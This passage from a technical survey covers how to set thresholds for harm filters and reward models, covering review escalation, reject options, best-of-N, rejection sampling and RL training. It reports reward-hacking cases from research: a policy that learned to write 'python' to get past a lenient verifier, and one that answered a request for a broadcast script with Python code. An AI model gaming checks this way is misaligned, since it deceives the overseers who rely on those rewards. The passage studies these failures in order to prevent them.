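| Capacity of 600 prompts | 0.9 | above 0.9 | 0.8 if capacity is 1,200 |

When the number of harmful prompts quadruples, the cost-based threshold becomes stricter, because 11% of the prompts between 0.6 and 0.7 are now harmful. The budget threshold doesn't change, since it depends only on harmless prompts, and the filter lets through 1,200 harmful prompts instead of 300. The capacity threshold becomes less strict, because the top band now holds 2,100 prompts, so 1,500 of them pass unread.

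The cost formula still sets the threshold at a 5% probability of harm in both cases, but a different score now corresponds to that probability. The same thing happens when a developer calibrates a filter on test data that is half harmful and then uses it on traffic that is 1% harmful. If harmful and harmless prompts otherwise look the same as they did in the test data, a score of 0.84 means a 5% chance of harm. A developer who kept the threshold at 0.05 would block far too many prompts.

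### Allow, review or block

Adding a reviewer creates two thresholds, as escalation did at Mozilla. Suppose a review costs $r$ and the reviewer is always right. If $h$ is the probability of harm, the filter should allow the prompt when $h < r/C_{FA}$, block it when $h > 1 - r/C_{FR}$, and send it to review in between.

With losses of 19 for a false accept, 1 for a false reject and 0.2 for a review, the thresholds are about 0.01 and 0.8. In the first table above, the filter would block the top band, allow the bottom one and send the 4,280 prompts in between to review. A smaller loss for review would move the thresholds further apart. If that loss rose to 0.95, the thresholds would meet at 0.05 and review would no longer be worthwhile.

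If the team can read only 1,700 of those prompts, it should start with the 1,100 that score between 0.7 and 0.8, although only 9% of them are harmful. Without a review, the filter would block them, at an average loss of 0.91 each. The average loss is 0.67 for blocking a prompt that scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.59 for allowing one that scores between 0.6 and 0.7. A review prevents the most loss when $h$ is 0.05, where allowing and blocking have the same average loss. So a team that can't review every prompt should read those nearest that point when the filter can block prompts by itself, and the most suspicious ones when the team is the only safeguard.

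Kramár and colleagues use a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the reviewer. A probe decides the clear cases, and Flash judges the prompts that score between two thresholds. The team chose the thresholds by trying pairs of values on validation data. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

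Anthropic has a similar system, in which a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A flag from the probe no longer means a refusal, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users.

### Why reward models lack a "good enough" point

Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a history question at 2 and 1. Scores of 12 and 11 would fit the labellers' choices equally well, but a threshold of 5 would reject both answers in the first case and accept both in the second.

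According to *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), this changes which responses are accepted when a reward model is used to keep the highest-scoring 30% across many prompts, or everything above one global threshold. It does not affect best-of-N or comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

In practice the scores still carry some information about absolute quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models, three of which were trained on pairs, using responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses that each model scored highest had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. They then estimated each prompt's average score from separate responses and subtracted it. This left the order within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected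 responses by 0.07 to 0.33. The differences in score between prompts were therefore not arbitrary, even though the pairwise loss does not constrain them.

A loss that does fix them works better. In another experiment, they trained the same small model either with the Bradley-Terry loss or to predict the ratings directly. When each model picked the best of four responses to a prompt, their picks' average ratings differed by only 0.016, which could easily be chance. When each selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the average rating was 0.180 higher for the model trained on ratings. A developer who tested only best-of-N would have missed nearly all of this difference.

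Thresholds on these scores also transfer badly to new data. A threshold that kept 30% of responses in one half of the data kept between 26% and 35% in the other half. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. Roitman recommends adding a calibration layer that converts reward scores to probabilities before using them as a safety check. A single increasing conversion for all prompts can correct the overall scale, but it keeps all responses in the same order, so it can't remove an offset that differs from prompt to prompt.

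### An option to reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let labellers reject all the responses instead of choosing one. Like the Bradley-Terry model, their model gives each response a true value plus Gumbel noise, but it also gives rejection a value, $C(x)$. This value depends on the prompt $x$ because people may tolerate small errors in a poem but not in a factual answer.

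The model then measures each response from that point. If $R_i$ is the value of response $i$ minus $C(x)$, rejection has a value of zero, and with $J$ responses the probability that the labeller chooses response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator represents rejection, which has a value of 0 ($e^0 = 1$). For two responses with values of 1 and −1, the labeller picks the better one 67% of the time, picks the worse one 9% of the time, and rejects both 24% of the time. Training works as it does for Bradley-Terry, but adding 10 to both values, which has no effect in Bradley-Terry, would make this model predict almost no rejections.

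The probability that a labeller prefers a response with value $R$ to rejection is $\sigma(R)$, which is one half when $R$ is zero. The cost formula therefore gives a threshold of $\log(C_{FA}/C_{FR})$, which is zero when both mistakes are equally bad and about 2.94 when a false accept is 19 times as bad as a false reject. Developers must not even out the number of rejections in the training data, because that would shift the zero point.

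Sampling more responses creates a further problem. On a hard prompt, where nearly every response is bad, each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad response. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with the number of samples. They treat a prompt as hard if a statistical test indicates that fewer than 5% of its responses are acceptable. With their settings, that means at most one of 150 responses scores above zero. From the scores on such prompts they find the threshold $\tau_N$ that satisfies

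$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0),$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of scores at or below $r$. The best of $N$ responses is then as likely to pass $\tau_N$ as a single response is to pass zero. If 99.5% of the scores are below zero, a threshold for the best of 32 has to be so high that a single response passes it only about 0.016% of the time.

### The film-review tests

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A small language model with 270 million parameters continued the openings of reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if its sentiment was positive. They simulated human labellers' choices with a program that used an existing sentiment classifier to score each continuation from −1 to 1, always scored rejection 0, and added Gumbel noise. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

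With a threshold of zero, false accepts under ordinary sampling rose from 104 at $N=1$ to 210 at $N=32$, even though the average true reward also rose. The method can run as a guardrail or an accelerator. The guardrail draws 16 responses and returns the best if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise, it draws 16 more and returns the best of all 32 only if it scores above 0.748. The accelerator also draws up to two batches of 16, but stops as soon as any response scores above zero.

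| Method | False accepts | False rejects | Share of acceptable outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold zero | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Guardrail | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |
| Accelerator | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |

The guardrail has 70% fewer false accepts than best-of-32, and the accelerator cuts the average time by 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds. But the guardrail adds 474 false rejects while avoiding 147 false accepts, so by the cost formula it is worthwhile only if a false accept is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false reject. That is plausible for a medical chatbot, but less so for one that suggests film reviews.

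The comparison also gives little evidence about whether the option to reject everything helps. All three methods used the same reward model, so the drop in false accepts came from a higher threshold. Showing that the new labels help would require a comparison with a Bradley-Terry model whose threshold was tuned on labelled examples.

The setting also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that the bar for an acceptable response varies by prompt. Rejection scored zero for every prompt, so the reward model never had to learn this variation. The simulated labellers followed exactly the formula that the model assumes, and they were very noisy. Even a continuation with the highest possible score of 1 would beat rejection only 73% of the time, so a developer who required a 95% chance could accept nothing. The figures of 70% and 22% are specific to this task, but the mathematical argument that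 a reject option fixes the zero point applies to any subject, as does the danger of overrated responses when $N$ grows.

### Later work on absolute quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) anchors the scale with labels instead of a reject option. Its model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and training uses labels of bad, normal and good to push responses into the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The labels reduced the calibration error on one benchmark from 10.6% to 5.2%. The model mostly gave scores at the high end of the scale to 100 responses that experts had picked as good, and at the low end to 100 they had picked as bad. Those are easy cases, though, and a threshold has to separate responses that are barely acceptable from those that just fall short.

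*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on four levels of satisfaction inferred from how users reacted to real answers, which should make its scores comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this model, and the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of averages for the six other reward models.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) includes refusals among the responses that its reward model compares for legal questions. When the supplied documents can't support an answer, the training pairs favour a refusal over any attempt to answer. A developer could then accept an answer only if it scores higher than a refusal to the same prompt, which would cancel any offset shared by all scores for that prompt. The training set is small, with 1,220 pairs from 100 questions, and it teaches the model more about when an answer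 is possible than about how good an answer must be.

Human labels for a broader test of the reject option already exist. Labellers for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both responses as invalid, but Rho and Lee note that the dataset's makers removed those examples before training.

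## Which reward errors matter in selection and reinforcement learning

How developers use a reward model determines which of its errors do the most harm. If they filter responses with a fixed accept threshold, an error matters only when it puts a response on the wrong side of the threshold. Choosing the best of several responses (best-of-N) and training a language model with reinforcement learning both favour the highest scores, so a bad response that the reward model rates as excellent can do far more harm than a good one it scores too low.

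### Rejection sampling and the limit set by false accepts

Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a verifier decides which answers to accept. The verifier can be a set of software tests, a second language model or a reward model with a threshold. It accepts right answers at a rate $T$, the true-accept rate, and wrong ones at a rate $F$, the false-accept rate. Of all the answers that rejection sampling draws, a share $pT$ are right and pass, and a share $(1-p)F$ are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

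$$A = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

With $p=0.2$, $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, this is $0.18/0.26$, or 69%. Halving the false-accept rate to 0.05 raises it to 82%, while accepting every right answer raises it only to 71%. Writing the formula as odds shows why:

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{T}{F}.$$

When a program draws answers until a filter accepts one, the filter affects the chance that the accepted answer is good only through the ratio $T/F$, where $T$ is the share of good answers it accepts and $F$ is the share of bad answers it accepts. Raising $T$ from 0.9 can increase this ratio by at most a ninth, but lowering $F$ can increase it by any factor. A false reject only adds time, because the program draws another answer. The average number of draws is $1/(pT+(1-p)F)$, where $p$ is the share of drawn answers that are good. With $p=0.2$, $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, the average is 3.8, and halving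 $F$ raises it to 4.5.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, point out that when the verifier is imperfect, accuracy has a limit that more computing power cannot raise. They studied HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, using its few original tests as the verifier and a much larger group of tests to judge which programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match the accuracy GPT-4o reached with one attempt. When returning a wrong program counted as harmful, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and sometimes zero.

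The limit matters less when the program can draw only a few answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a program that checks up to $N$ answers and fails if none passes. If $s = pT+(1-p)F$ is the chance that one answer passes, the chance of returning a right answer is

$$S_N = A\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The table applies it to the example with $p=0.2$.

| Maximum draws | $T=0.9$, $F=0.1$ | $F$ halved to 0.05 | $T$ raised to 1 |
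|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 48% | 52% | 52% |
| 16 | 69% | 80% | 71% |
| No limit | 69% | 82% | 71% |

Accepting every right answer helps slightly more than halving the false accepts when there are up to four draws, but it helps less when there are five or more.

Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where a language model scored each proposed fix. With one attempt per problem, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected good fixes and there was no second try. A planning program that fitted the formula to labelled examples used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. A reward model for this task would need to be accurate around different scores depending on the number of attempts.

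The ratio also predicts when combining several verdicts helps. Iyengar compared the verdict of one language model, drawn at random from eight, with the majority verdict of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the majority accepted 2.6% more of the right answers but 5.2% more of the wrong ones, so the ratio got slightly worse and accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. On the science questions of GPQA, the majority accepted 7% more right answers and 25% fewer wrong ones, and success with 64 samples rose by 4.8 percentage points.

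*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the accuracy lost in rejection sampling in terms of the difference $T-F$, which statisticians call Youden's index. The difference alone is not enough to compare verifiers. With $p=0.2$, three verifiers with a difference of 0.8 could have $T=0.8$ and $F=0$, $T=0.9$ and $F=0.1$, or $T=1$ and $F=0.2$, and their accepted answers would be right 100%, 69% and 56% of the time, respectively. The paper's formula also contains the overall acceptance rate $s$, and when nothing limits how selective the program may be, the formula simplifies to the share of accepted answers that are wrong, $(1-p)F/s$.

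A verifier's false-accept rate depends on which model's answers it checks. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of a weak model's passing programs were wrong. Iyengar found on the same benchmark that a strong model's wrong programs were more likely to pass. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Both results can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if every correct program passes, and the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, these pass rates mean that about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

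Adjusting the threshold for each language model can correct reward models' tendency to accept more wrong answers from larger models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models that Iyengar tested accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter language model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he set a separate threshold for each language model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, about as many as expected by chance.

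### What the two ends of the ROC curve predict

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for any one question, accuracy under rejection sampling depends only on $p$ and the verifier's ROC curve, which plots $T$ against $F$. As the threshold rises, the operating point moves towards the bottom left corner, and the ratio $T/F$ approaches the slope of the curve there, $T'(0)$. Accuracy approaches

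$$\frac{p\,T'(0)}{p\,T'(0) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.2$, the limiting accuracy is 69% for a slope of 9 and 90% for a slope of 36. If some right answers score above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and the limiting accuracy is 100%.

Errors at a lax threshold matter for a developer who can generate only a few samples. Such a threshold rejects only the lowest-scoring answers, so accuracy improves if nearly all of those are wrong. A reward model could identify these wrong answers well without being able to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. It would do well in tests with a few samples, but accuracy would stop improving as more were added.

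Dorner and colleagues prove that small-scale results alone can't show how accuracy will change with a larger budget. For any accuracies observed up to a given budget, one reward model that fits them eventually reaches 100% accuracy and another falls to zero. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, the ROC curve is concave and accuracy never falls as the threshold rises. Accuracy could still stay at the last value observed or climb to 100%.

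Tests of the theory used open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families to answer mathematics questions and to score the answers. The models generated 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and these were used to estimate the ROC curves and predict the accuracy of each method. On one question from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the verifiers performed almost identically up to best-of-3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few samples, but the larger one was more accurate with more samples.

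Dorner and colleagues predicted the simulated results for single questions very precisely, but they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curves and to run the simulations. The match therefore confirms their algebra more than it shows that a developer could forecast accuracy on new questions.

### Best-of-N and the best rival

In best-of-N, a response is selected if it scores higher than the other $N-1$ responses. The highest of those other scores acts as the threshold, and it changes with every draw. With $N=16$, it is above the 95th percentile of scores for the language model's responses about half the time.

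To find which scores matter, let $u$ be a response's score quantile, meaning the share of the model's responses to the prompt that score lower. The winner lies below $u$ only if all $N$ responses do, which has probability $u^N$. With $N=16$, the winner therefore comes from the top tenth by score with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the average true reward of the winner is a weighted integral over these quantiles. If $m(u)$ is the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$, the result is

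$$V_N = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\, m(u)\, du.$$

For $N=2$ the weight is $2u$, which rises gently across the whole range, so selection depends on ordinary ranking accuracy. Dorner and colleagues give a formula for the gain from a second sample that simplifies to $2p(1-p)(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12)$, where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. For larger $N$ the weight shifts towards the top of the range.

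Suppose the 1% of responses that a reward model scores highest are mostly wrong answers that look impressive, and 10% of them are right. In the rest of the top 10%, 70% of responses are right, and among all the others, 15% are.

| $N$ | Winner comes from the top tenth | Winner comes from the top hundredth | Winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 34% | 4% | 32% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% | 51% |
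| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 41% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 15% |

If 90% of the responses in the top hundredth were right instead, accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points at $N=4$ and 74 points at $N=256$. The correction affects only one response in a hundred, so it would hardly change the reward model's average error.

Even noise that follows a bell curve can produce this decline. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and both groups' scores follow bell curves. Right answers' scores have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 36% of answers scoring 2 are right, but only 13% of those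 scoring 4 are, because wrong answers' scores are more spread out and so more of them are very high. With enough samples, best-of-N would do worse than picking an answer at random, even though right answers score higher on average.

*Whether or Where?* reaches a similar result for reward errors whose size depends on response quality. If errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every quality level, drawing more samples keeps improving the selected response. If very large errors are common, drawing more samples eventually makes the selected response no better than a random one. If errors are largest for bad responses, even bell-curve errors can make it worse than a random one.

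Such failures were rare in the paper's tests on real responses, which covered several subjects, language models and reward models. Every failure came from code generation. A measure of accuracy among top-scoring responses predicted where a limit on $N$ would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. So a developer who improves average ranking accuracy will often improve best-of-$N$ too.

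Iyengar found that whether one reward score, which combined several weak verifiers, outperformed language-model judges depended on the type of question. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers the judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

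Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Rejection sampling stops as soon as an answer passes, so it uses more samples only when earlier ones fail. With unlimited samples, both methods reach the same accuracy.

### The exponential weight in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model the policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original policy $\pi_0$. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ. For a prompt with responses $y$ and reward $r(y)$, the new policy $\pi$ maximises

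$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Apart from a constant, this is $-\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the policy proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, so it is highest when the two policies are equal. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This rule has no threshold, so a small rise in score at any level makes a response somewhat more likely.

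Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this result to work out which errors matter. They measure true reward as a response's rank among the original policy's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward also ranges evenly from 0 to 1, but it may put responses in the wrong order. Let $q(u)$ be the true reward of the response with proxy reward $u$. Weighting each response by $e^{u/\beta}$ and dividing by the total weight, $\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}du = \beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, gives the average true reward after training:

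$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

This is the second part of their Theorem 1. The first part shows that the KL divergence doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so a bad reward model moves the policy as far as a good one, but in a worse direction.

The top tenth by proxy reward gets a fraction $(e^{1/\beta}-e^{0.9/\beta})/(e^{1/\beta}-1)$ of the weight. At $\beta=1$ that is 15%, slightly above the 10% it would get under equal weighting. At $\beta=0.1$ it is 63%, close to the 65% chance that the winner of best-of-10 comes from the top tenth. These values of $\beta$ apply only to rewards between 0 and 1. Multiplying every score by 10 would give a penalty of $\beta=1$ the effect that $\beta=0.1$ has here.

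The formula gives the most weight to responses with high proxy rewards, though Zhang and colleagues describe the result as showing that accuracy matters most for responses with high true reward. A bad response with a high proxy reward therefore matters a lot under the formula but not under their description. The table applies their formula to three kinds of error.

| Error in the proxy reward | Average true reward, $\beta=1$ | Average true reward, $\beta=0.1$ |
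|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Best tenth scored lowest, all others moved up | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Worst tenth scored highest, all others moved down | 0.53 | 0.37 |

At $\beta=1$, overlooking the best responses is almost as harmful as overrating the worst, but at $\beta=0.1$, overrating the worst lowers true reward by 0.53, about five times as much as overlooking the best does.

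Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly needs to tell excellent responses from great ones. But confusing these causes little loss in the table, and by their formula the loss can't exceed 0.1 if the confusion stays within the top tenth. They also calculate that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks only the top tenth correctly. That calculation puts the other nine-tenths in reverse order but assumes the model never makes the most harmful error, which is giving one of them a score in the top tenth.

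Measuring true reward by rank may also understate their point. If the original policy almost never writes an excellent response, the best and worst responses in its top tenth can differ greatly in quality even though their ranks differ by at most 0.1.

The threshold matters again when the reward is pass-or-fail. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the best policy approaches the output of rejection sampling as $\beta$ goes to zero. The limit set by false accepts then applies to training too, and the order of responses above the threshold has no effect.

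### Testing accuracy among the best responses

Zhang and colleagues tested their conclusion with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. One criterion for a medical question might be that the answer recommends urgent imaging. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

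GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt alone. In the other versions, it also compared pairs of responses and added criteria that distinguished them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote the "good" responses, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the "great" ones. One version used four pairs of great responses, and another used four pairs from a wider range of strong models. In both, each round compared the two responses that scored highest on the current rubric.

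The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each set of rubrics and used GPT-4.1 to judge how often the resulting model beat Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. They also tested how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. Pairs from Qwen3-8B represented the high-reward region, and pairs from the base model before this training represented the low-reward region.

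| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Win rate on health prompts | Accuracy, high-reward region | Accuracy, low-reward region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Two strong responses often meet the same criteria and tie, and the team counted ties as wrong, so accuracy below 50% does not mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing.

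The comparison between one good pair and one great pair supports the theory best. The great pair made the rubrics less accurate in the low-reward region and more accurate in the high-reward region, and the policy won more often. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could favour the qualities it tends to detect. But the score on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, was also higher with the great pair (0.316) than with the good pair (0.291).

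The last two rows fit less well. Four great pairs gave the highest accuracy in the high-reward region, but the diverse pairs gave the highest win rate. The diverse pairs also gave the highest accuracy in the low-reward region, so overall accuracy may have mattered too. The 1.3-percentage-point gap in high-reward accuracy comes from only 1,000 prompts and could easily be due to chance. The diverse version won slightly more often on all four sets of prompts, by 0.4 to 3 points.

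The rubrics also affected how long training could continue before the win rate fell. With the initial rubrics or only one pair, the win rate peaked early and then fell quickly, but it stayed high for much longer with several diverse pairs.

### Errors that training can find

The exponential formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would produce. In practice, training adjusts the policy using the responses it samples, so a reward error matters only if the policy samples responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

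Purely random errors can do surprisingly little harm. If a verifier gives a reward of 1 to right answers at rate $T$ and to wrong ones at rate $F$, and its mistakes are otherwise random, a right answer earns on average $T-F$ more than a wrong one. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Common training methods compare each response with others to the same prompt, which cancels any reward they all share, so the errors mostly slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, so tolerance varies a lot.

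False accepts that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the policy can learn the pattern. In another study in the survey, a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first.

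Many false accepts in real tests don't have such a pattern. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One group earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the two groups of the main model differed by only 0.20 points, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75.

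About half of the programs that passed only the weaker tests were wrong. Their share did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. The weaker tests rewarded mistakes specific to each task, so the policy could carry little over to other tasks. The experiment lasted 400 steps and used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find patterns that these models missed.

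Errors in the middle of the reward scale can also matter, because they can change how long training takes even when the responses they affect are unimportant in the final policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that responses with low proxy rewards barely affect the outcome of policy-gradient training, the standard method of reinforcement learning. Responses with mediocre rewards can become more probable during training and slow progress for a very long time. If the reward model underrates these responses, the policy moves past them sooner and learns faster.

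### A region that moves during training

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that making a reward model accurate for the best responses before training is not enough. As the policy improves, it produces responses that were not available when the reward model was built, and some of them get high scores for the wrong reasons.

In their mathematical model, training is a series of steps, each with a KL penalty measured from the latest policy. At step $t$, the update multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r_t}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $r_t$ the current reward. After $K$ steps with a fixed reward, the total factor is $e^{\eta K r}$, the same as in a single optimisation with $\beta = 1/(\eta K)$. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\eta=1$, the top tenth of the original responses by proxy reward has 15% of the probability after one step and 63% after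 ten.

A small error that persists can therefore outweigh a large initial advantage. Suppose a bad response starts out 100 times rarer than a good one but scores 0.1 higher. With $\eta=1$, the odds of the bad response relative to the good one grow by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ at each step, and the bad response becomes more common at step 47. A test on the original policy's responses would probably have missed the error. Li and colleagues state that their analysis shows which errors need correcting but does not guarantee that their method will correct them.

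The method, CARE, updates the rubrics throughout training. For each prompt, it compares the policy's highest-scoring current response with an anchor, a strong response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. A language model judges whether the top response meets each criterion in substance or by exploiting a loophole. If it finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one, and a response that violates the added criterion gets no reward. Otherwise, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two responses and makes that a criterion.

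One user asked for a script for a sports broadcast, and the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy returned Python code, which passed. CARE compared the code with the anchor and added a criterion that the script must be for a broadcast.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and measured how often its responses beat the GPT-4.1 anchors. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With CARE, it rose from 24% at step 100 to 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300, averaged over three runs. Because the anchors also shaped the training, the team tested against a separate opponent, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, and the win rate rose from 16% before training to 69% at step 300. Each training step with CARE took 41% longer than with fixed rubrics.

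Both parts of the method contributed. A version that only added finer distinctions improved quickly, then declined after about step 200. A version that only closed loopholes was steadier but ended 23 percentage points below the full method. The first result fits the calculation above, in which telling great responses apart helps little if bad ones can still rank at the top. The anchors also mattered. Two other language models both agreed with 95.2% of CARE's judgements about loopholes when it had an anchor and with 65.3% when it had none.

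Gupta and Joshi provide some separate evidence that a verifier's errors change with the policy. The verifier they describe rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak language model but only 17% of those from a stronger one, though the comparison did not involve reinforcement learning.

The CARE experiments show that updating rubrics during training can keep a policy improving for longer. They give less evidence that the updates need to focus on the highest scores, because Li and colleagues always used the highest-scoring response to each prompt. A direct test would run the same method on a randomly chosen response instead, with the same anchors and number of comparisons.

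## Weighting the loss, or training evenly and setting the threshold afterwards

A developer who has chosen an accept threshold can use it to weight the training loss (threshold weighting) or apply it only to the finished scores (even training). Even training also weights thresholds, because every standard loss for estimating a probability gives some weight to each possible threshold.

### The thresholds inside a standard loss

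Let $p$ be the true probability that an output is harmful and $\hat p$ a filter's estimate of it. Suppose that the filter blocks outputs with $\hat p$ above a threshold $t$, and that a false reject costs $t$ and a false accept costs $1-t$. These costs sum to 1, and by the cost formula $t$ is the best threshold for them.

Now imagine many filters that share the estimate $\hat p$ but block at different thresholds. If the output is harmless, every filter with a threshold below $\hat p$ wrongly blocks it, at a cost of $t$. If the output is harmful, every filter with a threshold above $\hat p$ lets it through, at a cost of $1-t$. Adding up these costs, with a weight $w(t)$ on each threshold, gives a loss for the estimate:

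$$\ell(0,\hat p)=\int_0^{\hat p} t\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad \ell(1,\hat p)=\int_{\hat p}^{1} (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

The first integral is the loss on a harmless output, and the second is the loss on a harmful one. With $w(t)=2$, they equal $\hat p^2$ and $(1-\hat p)^2$, which is squared error. With $w(t)=1/(t(1-t))$, they equal $-\log(1-\hat p)$ and $-\log\hat p$, which is cross-entropy (log loss).

*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) traces this idea to the 1960s and credits its most general form to Schervish, who showed in 1989 that essentially every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of this kind. Under a proper rule, the true probability has the lowest expected loss, though other estimates can tie with it unless the rule is strictly proper. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares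 Schervish's result to the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into simple waves.

The same weights determine how much an error adds to the expected loss. An estimate of $\hat p$ exceeds the lowest possible expected loss by

$$\int |t-p|\,w(t)\,dt,$$

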